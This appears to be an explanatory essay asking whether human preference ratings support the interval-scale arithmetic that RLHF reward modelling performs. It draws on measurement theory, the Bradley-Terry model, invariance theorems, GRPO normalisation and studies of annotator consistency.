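# Are human preference ratings measured at the level reward modelling assumes?

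## Scale types and how human judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's opinions of the models' responses. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as tone, clarity or the merit of a poem. People judge a sample of responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements as a single number, and developers train the language model to write responses that get a high number. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a commercial model.

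The middle step, reward modelling, converts judgements into numbers. Measurement theory, a field that developed between physics, psychology and philosophy, studies when such a conversion is legitimate. Numbers have many properties: 4 is greater than 3, it exceeds 3 by exactly as much as 3 exceeds 2, and it is twice 2. The things people attach numbers to may share only some of these properties. If someone gives one answer a 4 and another a 2, they presumably think the first is better. But they may not think the difference is the same as between a 5 and a 3, and much of the arithmetic in reward modelling depends on those differences being equal.

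### One prompt, two responses

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the process into three steps. A developer first fine-tunes a language model until it can follow a user's questions, then collects human judgements and trains a reward model on them, and finally trains the language model against the reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe most early work copied, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

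Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies the book, compares two answers about the capital of France. Response A is the single word "Paris". Response B adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. An annotator, the person who judges the answers, can report an opinion of them in several formats.

One kind of judgement is a rating, in which the annotator scores each response separately on a fixed scale. On the five-point scale that Lambert gives as typical, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, 4 means correct, clear and useful, and 5 means all of that and notably helpful. Response A might get a 3 and response B a 4. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product also collect ratings, on a two-point scale.

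In a pairwise choice the annotator sees both responses and picks the better one, here B. No number comes into it.

A graded comparison is a pairwise choice that also records how much better the winner is. A common version has five options, running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight, which leaves no middle option, so the annotator has to lean one way. Developers store these answers as integers, so a file of graded comparisons can look just like a file of ratings, even though each number describes a pair of responses rather than a single response.

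According to Lambert, almost all developers then drop the grades and train on pairs marked only "chosen" and "rejected", keeping any ratings separately. Ratings can also be converted to pairs. UltraFeedback is a dataset of AI-generated judgements, and its builders paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into every possible pair, giving 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

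There are exceptions. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the training formula based on the size of the preference, so that a strong preference pushed the two rewards further apart than a slight one. In Lambert's example, a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2 give a margin of 3. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale. A developer can also skip the pairs and use regression to predict the rating itself.

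The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on the end. It reads a prompt *x* and a response *y* and outputs one number, the reward *r*(*x*, *y*). The standard way to train it rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In that model the logarithm of the odds of choosing one response over another equals the difference between their rewards. If *y*₍c₎ is the response the annotator chose and *y*₍r₎ the one they rejected, the training loss for the pair is

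$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}
$$

Here σ turns a difference in reward into a probability of being chosen. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over all pairs. If the model gives response B a reward of 1.2 and response A a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and the predicted probability that an annotator picks B is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked B and 1.31 if they picked A. The unit of these rewards is the logit, the logarithm of the odds. Whether real choices follow the formula has to be tested empirically and depends on further conditions.

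The reward model then stands in for the annotator. The language model being trained, called the policy in the RLHF literature, is treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It writes responses to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward over the policy's own responses, minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The annotator's preference for B, first recorded as a click, is now a decimal number that the algorithm averages with thousands of others.

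### Stevens's four scales

The usual terms for describing what information such numbers can convey came out of a dispute about measuring loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. The committee debated for seven years, using the sone scale of loudness as its test case, and never agreed. One member argued that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus was meaningless until someone defined what it meant to add sensations. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped devise the sone scale, thought the disagreement was really about the meaning of "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed counting any assignment of numerals by rule as measurement, and then distinguishing between kinds of measurement.

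Stevens distinguished four kinds of measurement scale. They differ in what a procedure establishes about the objects and, correspondingly, in how freely one can change the numbers without losing information. A change that loses no information is called an admissible transformation.

| Scale | What the procedure establishes | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
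| Ordinal | Also which of two is greater | Any increasing function | Mohs scale of mineral hardness |
| Interval | Also which differences are equal | *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Also which ratios are equal | *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Length, weight, temperature in kelvins |

Going down the table, the numbers carry more and the freedom to change them shrinks.

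Temperature can be measured on more than one type of scale. A thermoscope, which reacts to heat but has no calibrated degrees, can show only that one room is warmer than another, so its readings are ordinal. An ordinary thermometer gives an interval scale. For example, 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and the second gap is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18). But the ratio of the second temperature to the first is 2 in Celsius and 1.36 in Fahrenheit. Larroulet Philippi (2021) uses these two temperatures in *On Measurement Scales* to show why Celsius readings can't establish that one place is twice as hot as another. The doubling comes from where the Celsius scale puts its zero. On the Kelvin scale, where the zero is not a convention, the ratio is about 1.04.

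The attribute was temperature throughout, and only the measurement procedure changed. Similarly, quality may come in equal steps, but annotators' ratings of it could still be ordinal if nothing the annotators did makes the steps between ratings equal.

Ordinal numbers can always be averaged, but how the averages compare can depend on which numbers are used to represent the order. Larroulet Philippi gives an example using the Mohs scale, which orders minerals by which can scratch which. One group of minerals has hardness 2, 3 and 4, and another has 3, 3 and 3, so both average 3. Replacing each number n with 2^n preserves the order, so the new numbers record the scratching equally well, but the first group now averages 9.3 and the second 8.

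In measurement theory, a statement about measured values is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scale. "The two groups have the same average hardness" was true on one set of labels and false on another equally good set, so it isn't meaningful on an ordinal scale. A meaningful statement can still be false, such as "talc is harder than diamond", which is false on every version of the Mohs scale.

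Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, sort some everyday claims this way. The claim that the novelist Stendhal weighed 150 on a certain day in 1839 has no clear content until someone names the unit. The claim that he weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen is meaningful because the ratio is the same in pounds and kilograms. Saying that today's highest temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's is not meaningful, since the ratio depends on the thermometer's scale. A ratio between two *differences* in temperature is meaningful, because the arbitrary zero cancels in the subtraction and the arbitrary unit cancels in the division.

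The claims we make about the Paris answers can be sorted the same way. "B got a higher rating than A" requires only an order. "B beats A by as much as some third response beats B" requires an interval scale. Using ratings of 4 and 3 to claim that "B is a third better than A" requires a ratio scale, and few people would defend that claim. The second claim is the contested one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of people rating their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. On the face of it, the entry says, there is no reason to think that opinion strengthens as much from 5 to 6 as from 6 to 7.

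There is room between the rows of Stevens's table. Suppose a researcher doesn't know that the steps on a scale are equal, but does know that no step is three or more times as large as any other. That researcher knows more than an order, and can rule out many increasing transformations, the one that turned 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 8 and 16 possibly among them if the scale is long enough. Larroulet Philippi argues from cases like this that the choice between "ordinal" and "interval" is too coarse for much real research. The point matters for ratings, where a verdict of "not interval" need not mean that the distances are worthless. (Some statisticians, such as Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object more broadly to the use of Stevens's types as a guide to data analysis.)

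### What would earn a scale its place

Stevens's table sorts scales by the operations behind them, but it contains no proof that a particular set of observations is enough to establish a particular scale type. Later theorists set out to supply such proofs, and their approach is called the representational view of measurement.

On this view, to measure is to map observed relations among things to relations among numbers. Measurement starts with what Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call an empirical structure, which is a set of objects and the relations observed between them, without the rest of the experiment. Suppes and Zinnes pose two problems, which are to show that a faithful map into the numbers exists and to find out how many such maps there are.

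Length is the standard illustration. We can compare two rods by laying them side by side, and we can join two rods end to end and compare the result with a third. The aim is to give each rod a number so that longer rods get larger numbers and the number for two joined rods is the sum of their separate numbers. A representation theorem lists conditions on the rods under which this is possible. If *a* is at least as long as *b* and *b* is at least as long as *c*, then *a* must be at least as long as *c*. The order of joining must make no difference to the length. Joining the same rod to each of two others must not change how they compare, and enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, must be longer than any given rod. One can check most of these conditions with rods, though Luce and Suppes note that the last is not directly testable.

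Once a map exists, the uniqueness theorem shows how other faithful maps can differ from it. For rods, any two faithful maps differ only by a positive multiplier, such as the one that converts inches to centimetres. These multipliers are exactly the admissible transformations of a ratio scale. On this view, scale type has to be proved from the observations and is not the analyst's choice.

Suppose an annotator compares responses instead of rods, judging every pair among four responses without ties. Suppose also that the choices are consistent, so that whenever B beats A and C beats B, C also beats A. Giving each response one point, plus one for every response it beats, produces a faithful map with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. But 1, 2, 3 and 400 fit the same choices equally well, as does any other increasing set of four numbers. An order on its own therefore produces only an ordinal scale, and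 later arithmetic cannot derive distances from it.

Measuring distances requires observations about distances. Suppes and Zinnes describe a listener who hears four sounds and judges whether the difference in pitch between one pair is at most as large as the difference between the other. This judgement relates four sounds at once and contains information that no list of two-way comparisons does. Of the usual feedback formats, a graded comparison comes closest to it, because an annotator who marks one pair "much better" and another "better" has ordered two differences, at least if they use the words consistently.

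Bradley-Terry reward modelling instead starts from how often people choose one response over another and computes the distances from those frequencies. Suppes and Zinnes class it as derived measurement, in which new numbers are computed from existing ones. It also requires a representation theorem, but here the conditions apply to the frequencies.

Philosophers disagree about how much of measurement, as scientists practise it, the representational view explains. Rizza (2025) defends the view against recent critics, including Larroulet Philippi, arguing that they have separated the theory from the scientific enquiry that motivated it. The view has a fairly modest use for reward modelling. It helps identify which feature of the numbers each arithmetical operation on human feedback treats as real, so that one can ask which observations, if any, produced that feature.

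### The operations and what they seem to need

| Operation | Where it occurs | Scale it appears to presuppose | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Comparing responses or models by mean rating | Interval | Is the step from 2 to 3 as large as the step from 4 to 5? |
| Subtracting | Turning ratings of 5 and 2 into a margin of 3 | Interval, with a unit that can convert into logits | Does a gap of one point mean the same anywhere on the scale? |
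| Regressing | Training a reward model to predict the rating itself | Interval | Would the model rank responses differently if the top label were 10 instead of 5? |
| Fitting choice probabilities | Training with the Bradley-Terry loss | Ordinal for each single choice; interval for the rewards that come out | When do choice frequencies contain distances, and are they distances in strength of preference? |
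| Pooling people | Training one reward model on many annotators | Interval, with a unit common to everyone and, for ratings, a common zero | Is one person's 4, or one person's narrow win, the same size as another's? |
| Maximising expected reward | Training the policy | Interval at least | Is one more unit of reward worth the same at the bottom of the range as at the top? |

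## What policy training needs from the reward number

Measurement theory classifies a scale by which changes to its numbers would preserve the observations behind them. We can similarly ask which changes to the reward would leave the trained policy unchanged. In RLHF, annotators' judgements have to decide between two sets of rewards if those rewards lead to different policies, but not if they lead to the same one.

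Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. Several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. The data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits them gives the same result for that purpose. So we need to know how much ambiguity policy training can tolerate, and whether pairwise choices leave more than that.

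### Expected reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and everyone agrees that C is better than B and B is better than A. One policy always gives B. Another gives A half the time and C the other half. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the first policy has an expected reward of 1 and the second has 2, so the second is better. If the rewards are 0, 3 and 4, the first policy has an expected reward of 3 and the second still has 2, so the first is better. The order of the responses is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the order alone which policy is better.

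A policy is in effect a lottery over responses, and preference theory traditionally uses lotteries to define distances between options. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) restates the classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as that person does. The function is unique up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, which makes it an interval scale in Stevens's sense. Equal distances also have a concrete meaning, because someone prefers A to B by as much as C to D if they are indifferent between a coin flip for A or D and one for B or C.

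A language model is slightly more complicated, because it has a separate lottery for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, work out this case. Write the expected reward of a policy π, summed over prompts, as

$$
J(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)
$$

Their theorem is that two reward functions *r* and *r*′ rank all policies identically if and only if

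$$
r'(x, y) = a\, r(x, y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0
$$

The multiplier *a* must be the same for every prompt, but the added term *b*(*x*) can differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for all responses to a given prompt.

These changes do not alter the ranking of policies. The probabilities of the responses to a prompt sum to 1, so adding *b*(*x*) to all their rewards adds *b*(*x*) to the expected reward for that prompt, whatever the policy. The new total expected reward is therefore *a* times the old one plus a constant.

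No other change is harmless. If *r*′ ranks policies as *r* does, then a policy's expected reward under *r*′ must be some increasing function *f* of its expected reward under *r*. A mixture that follows one policy with probability λ and another otherwise has an expected reward equal to the weighted average of theirs, under both *r* and *r*′. So *f* must turn weighted averages into weighted averages, and the only increasing functions that do this are straight lines. Expected reward under *r*′ is therefore *a* times expected reward under *r*, plus a constant. This means *r*′ − *a*·*r* has the same expected value under every policy, which is only possible if moving probability from one response to another never changes that value. For each prompt *x*, then, *r*′ − *a*·*r* is the same number for all responses, and that number is *b*(*x*).

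Policy training needs rewards on something close to an interval scale. Each prompt can have its own zero, so a reward of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another doesn't show that the first response is better. But all prompts need a common unit, because a gain of 3 on one has to be comparable with a gain of 2 on another.

The theorem concerns the ranking of *all* policies, but a developer may want only the best one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), includes the result that if training could produce any policy, the best one would give the top response to every prompt. Ordering the responses within each prompt would then be enough to find it. In practice, the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, and a network with a fixed number of weights can't adjust its answer to every prompt independently. Skalse and colleagues add that reinforcement-learning algorithms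 often fail to find a global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. When the ideal policy is out of reach, the choice among the remaining ones depends on the distances between rewards.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

With the penalty included, the quantity that RLHF maximises for each prompt is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)
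$$

Here π₍ref₎ is the reference policy, normally the model that training starts from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy has a known formula:

$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)
$$

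*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to 1. Adding *b*(*x*) to the rewards multiplies both *Z*(*x*) and every numerator for that prompt by exp(*b*(*x*)/β), so the change cancels. Multiplying all rewards by *a* has the same effect as dividing β by *a*, so a developer who doubles the rewards can get the old policy back by doubling β. The overall unit is therefore not much of a problem, since the developer has to choose β anyway.

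Uneven stretching has a different effect, which we can see with the same three responses when the reference policy gives each of them the same probability and β = 1.

| Rewards of A, B and C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

The order is the same in both rows, but the second policy almost always gives C. No choice of β would make the second set of rewards produce the first set of probabilities, because matching the odds between A and B requires β = 1 and matching the odds between B and C requires β = 3.

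*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with rewards from a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer one response to a reference response 99% of the time, and a second response to the same reference 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the Bradley-Terry rewards multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10. If the developer instead uses the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference as the reward, the responses stay in the same order but the factor is only 1.01.

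Wang and colleagues prefer the second version. They argue that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably. When they trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the transformed reward gave higher win rates for a given distance from the starting model. This is some evidence for their transformation, but the ranking of responses alone doesn't determine it. They also had to make an assumption about the goal, that a response counts as good if people would prefer it to the reference.

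Their paper also shows that *b*(*x*) is harmless only if nobody applies a nonlinear transformation to the rewards afterwards. If two responses to a prompt have rewards of 0 and 1, and a developer passes these directly through the log-probability formula, the gap between them becomes 0.38. If the reward model had scored them 5 and 6, which fits the same pairwise choices equally well, the gap would be 0.004. Wang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt before the transformation.

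### Gains on different prompts

A choice between two improvements shows why rewards need a common unit. Suppose a developer must choose between policy P, which raises the reward on one prompt from 0 to 3, and policy Q, which raises the reward on another prompt from 5 to 7. P's gain is 3 and Q's is 2, so the developer picks P. Squaring these rewards keeps the responses to each prompt in the same order, but P's gain becomes 9 and Q's becomes 24, so the developer picks Q instead.

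Squaring the rewards changes distances within each prompt as well as between prompts, but a much milder change can also reverse the result. If we double the rewards on the second prompt and leave the first alone, Q's gain becomes 4, which is more than P's 3. Doubling preserves the interval scale within each prompt and changes only the size of the second prompt's units relative to the first's.

The relative scale of rewards across prompts matters even when improvements on different prompts don't compete directly. In the formula for the best penalised policy, doubling the rewards on a single prompt has the same effect as halving β for that prompt. The policy then moves further from the reference on that prompt than on others, only because its rewards are on a larger scale.

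Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it had started. I would not read all of these increases as forced trade-offs between prompts, since some held-out examples could get worse simply because the training generalised badly to them. The result does show that the average can improve while particular prompts get worse, and pairwise choices don't show which prompts it is acceptable to make worse.

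### Selecting responses instead of training a policy

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward. This requires only the order of the rewards, so the user gets C whether the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 4. *Whether or Where?* (2026) makes this point formally. Its proof uses only the ranking of the scores, so the conclusions hold under any strictly increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt.

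Whether best-of-*n* is a good method depends on the developer's goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that, among methods that sample responses and score them, best-of-*n* is optimal up to a logarithmic factor for maximizing win rate, which is how often the chosen response beats a competing one. It is not optimal in this sense for maximizing expected reward. The results can differ because a win rate counts a narrow win and a huge one equally.

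Developers sometimes use reward models to choose responses *across* prompts, for example by filtering a training set to the top 30% of all responses to all prompts. Here *b*(*x*) matters a great deal, because it moves all the responses to a prompt up or down the list together. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with six reward models on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, with four rated responses per prompt. It subtracted from each response's score the average score of some separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses, and the average helpfulness of the selection fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

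Unshifted scores were still useful for this kind of filtering, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine *b*(*x*). The responses selected using these scores had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection, and three of the six models had learned from pairwise choices. The scores evidently contain some information about the level of each prompt, though nothing in the training objective guarantees this.

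Filtering needs an order across prompts, which policy training can do without. Unlike policy training, though, it doesn't need distances. Squaring a set of positive scores changes the distances between them but leaves the selection the same.

### Normalised and ranked rewards

Many current training methods rescale the rewards for each prompt, which changes what they need from the reward number. The best-known is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 model. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes each response more or less likely.

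Vojnovic and Yun (2025) observe in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the advantages stay the same under any shift and any positive rescaling of the group's rewards, so the multiplier *a* no longer has to be the same for all prompts. In groups of two responses, only the order of the rewards matters, because the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1. In larger groups, the spacing also matters. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while rewards of 0, 1 and 4 give about −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37.

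GRPO uses the standard deviation of the rewards in each group as its unit, but this doesn't solve the problem of the common unit, because nobody asked the annotators whether that unit is right. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which one group of responses has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After normalisation both groups have the same advantages, so a set of near-ties has as much influence on training as a set with large differences in quality.

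When responses are simply right or wrong and groups are large, GRPO gives a small improvement on a prompt a weight of 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the policy gets the prompt right (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). The weight is about 4.6 for a prompt that the policy solves 5% or 95% of the time, and 2 for one that it solves half the time. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives all prompts the same weight.

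Whether the division matters in practice depends on the kind of reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a Bradley-Terry style reward, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the responses. Its explanation is that when the rewards in a group are close together, much of the difference between them is noise, and dividing by a small number magnifies it. In a diagnostic run for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, the version without the division also improved faster and peaked higher. But *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, compared three ways of normalising and found no significant effect on evaluation performance. These findings are compatible, because *Jointly Reinforcing* also found that normalisation has little effect when rewards are sparse and free of noise, as they tend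 to be for mathematics problems with checkable answers. The choice of unit seems to matter when the rewards come from human judgements.

Some methods also discard the distances between rewards for the same prompt. *HumorGen* (2026), a project on training models to write jokes, tested advantages that depend only on rank and are evenly spaced from 1 for the best response to −1 for the worst. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1, 0 and 1, and so do rewards of 0, 1 and 4. The project had initially kept the distances, reasoning that ranking would destroy information about how strong the preferences were.

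A more principled version, in *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024), replaces each response's reward with the proportion of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. No increasing transformation of the original reward can change this proportion. The new reward's average over a policy's responses is that policy's win rate against the reference policy, so maximising it has a clear meaning. The method requires only an ordering of the responses to each prompt.

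But the new reward is also a number, and training treats its distances as real. Going from the middle of the reference policy's responses to the very top is worth 0.5 on every prompt. That is so whether the responses differ in the placement of a comma or in whether they recommend a lethal dose. A developer who truly wants to maximise win rate should be happy with this. A developer who wants to do the most good for users has swapped one assumption about distances for another. *InfAlign* itself applies further transformations to the proportions, depending on how the developer will use the model. (With a small enough β the choice matters less. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of increasing functions of such proportions, the best policy then converges to the same solution, because nearly all the probability goes to responses at the very top.)

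| Use of the reward | Changes that leave the result the same | What the reward must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | Any increasing function, which can differ by prompt | Order within each prompt |
| Keeping the top responses across prompts | One increasing function for all prompts | Order across all prompts |
| Maximising expected reward | *a*·*r* + *b*(*x*), with one *a* for all prompts (and β multiplied by *a* if there is a penalty) | Distances, in a unit common to all prompts |
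| GRPO with groups of three or more | *a*(*x*)·*r* + *b*(*x*), with *a*(*x*) positive | Distances within each prompt |
| GRPO with groups of two, or rewards based on rank | Any increasing function, which can differ by prompt | Order within each prompt |

### An impossibility theorem

Standard RLHF is in the third row, but a list of pairwise choices seems to supply only what the first row needs. Whitfill and Slocum consider datasets in which each entry consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response is better. They prove that no algorithm can use such a dataset, however large, to pick the most preferred policy for every possible set of available policies and every possible preference over policies.

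The proof needs only two policies and two prompts. Suppose the first prompt is a medical question and the second asks for a birthday poem. Policy 1 gives the better medical answer, policy 2 writes the better poem, and the policies are otherwise identical. Two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt, but the first cares more about the medical answer and prefers policy 1 overall, while the second cares more about the poem and prefers policy 2.

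Since the developers agree on every pairwise choice, their datasets are identical, so an algorithm has to return the same policy for both. Whether it returns policy 1 or policy 2, it fails the developer who needed the other one.

Whitfill and Slocum also give a numerical version. One model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another makes stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts. Counting wins would select the second model because it wins on two of the three prompts, even though its improvements total only 0.4, compared with 100 for the first.

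Whitfill and Slocum take the preference over policies to be that of a single developer, so the disagreement in the proof is not between annotators, and the theorem would apply even if every annotator had the same opinions. The theorem does not imply that pairwise choices usually lead to the wrong policy. If one available policy is better than the others on every prompt, no weighing is necessary. Otherwise, an algorithm may often guess the weights well enough, but it can't get them from the data.

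The developer could supply the weights separately, for example by marking the medical prompts as ten times as important. The theorem permits this because the weights would come from outside the dataset. But a weight for each prompt wouldn't settle choices within a single prompt, such as the earlier one between always giving B and mixing A with C, which the order of the three responses also left open. Asking people to compare whole models would provide the missing information directly, but Whitfill and Slocum estimate that one such comparison could take a person weeks. They propose asking annotators how much money an improvement would be worth to them.

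There is an easier way around the theorem, which assumes that choices are free of error. Under that assumption, each entry in the dataset records which response really is better, so asking again would always produce the same answer. Real annotators are less consistent. If they make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, the frequency of their mistakes contains information about how far apart the responses are in quality.

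Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can determine more about the reward than perfect ones. Perfect comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards, while comparisons whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula also reveal the distances between them, provided there are enough comparisons to establish the exact probability of each choice. They stress that the result relies "very heavily" on the precise form of the errors and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of error would not have the same property.

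Real datasets fall far short of those conditions. Whitfill and Slocum point out that these datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, and we can't tell from one comparison how often the annotator would have chosen the other response.

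## Whether the same annotator gives the same answer twice

Even an ordinal scale requires annotators to give much the same ratings when asked again. Suppose an annotator gives the one-word answer "Paris" a 3 on Monday and a 5 on Thursday, and gives a longer answer a 4 on both days. The longer answer ranks higher on Monday and lower on Thursday, so the ratings don't put the two answers in a consistent order, let alone a fixed distance apart.

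The Bradley-Terry model allows an annotator to choose differently when shown the same pair of answers again, as long as the probability of each choice is stable. For example, an annotator might pick the longer answer 75% of the time. If that rate drops to 40% when the longer answer appears on the right of the screen instead of the left, the number that the reward model learns depends on the screen layout.

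Researchers check whether an annotator is consistent by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the judgement changes. Test-retest consistency means that a person judges the same item the same way at different times. Framing consistency means that the judgement stays the same when the content is worded differently, and order consistency means that it stays the same when the items appear in a different order. For choices, the usual measure is the share of repeated items on which the person gives the same answer. On a 100-point slider, requiring an exact match would be too strict, so researchers allow a tolerance, such as 15 points.

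### Asking people again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. Six pairs appeared twice in each session, with the patients' sides and the order of their details reshuffled. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time. Answers were most stable when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient, and less stable when the facts favoured different patients.

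Choices between chatbot responses may be less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could be chance. Some people may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. But the gap is in the same direction as in the kidney study, and it fits the pattern Bradley-Terry modelling relies on, in which people change their answers more often when two options are close.

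Annotators are much more consistent on some judgements. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than quality, because annotators don't have to decide what they prefer.

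A changed answer isn't always a mistake. In a test for *DRACULA* (2026), 18 people re-selected the actions they wanted a research assistant to take on their own queries. One of them first asked for definitions of fall detection, with the report's intended audience in mind, but later dropped them as unnecessary when thinking about reading the report rather than sharing it. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) changed their minds about a model's advice after running its code or trying its recipe. In cases like these the later judgement is presumably better, but a simple retest would count the change as error.

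### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets of ratings. For the first, PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), 1,500 people talked to language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. For the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 annotators each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

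Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms included a planned retest, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find near-duplicates that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, in which the model answers "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

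The percentages are not retest rates, though. In PRISM, near-duplicate prompts often had different responses. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same response, and in 44 of those the response also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the annotator may simply have liked one response more. To turn the 44 into a rate, we would need to know how many identical items got similar ratings, and the paper doesn't give that number. (An appendix also reports that 55% of 43,933 similar PRISM pairs were inconsistent, at the same similarity threshold, and it isn't clear why the two counts differ so much.)

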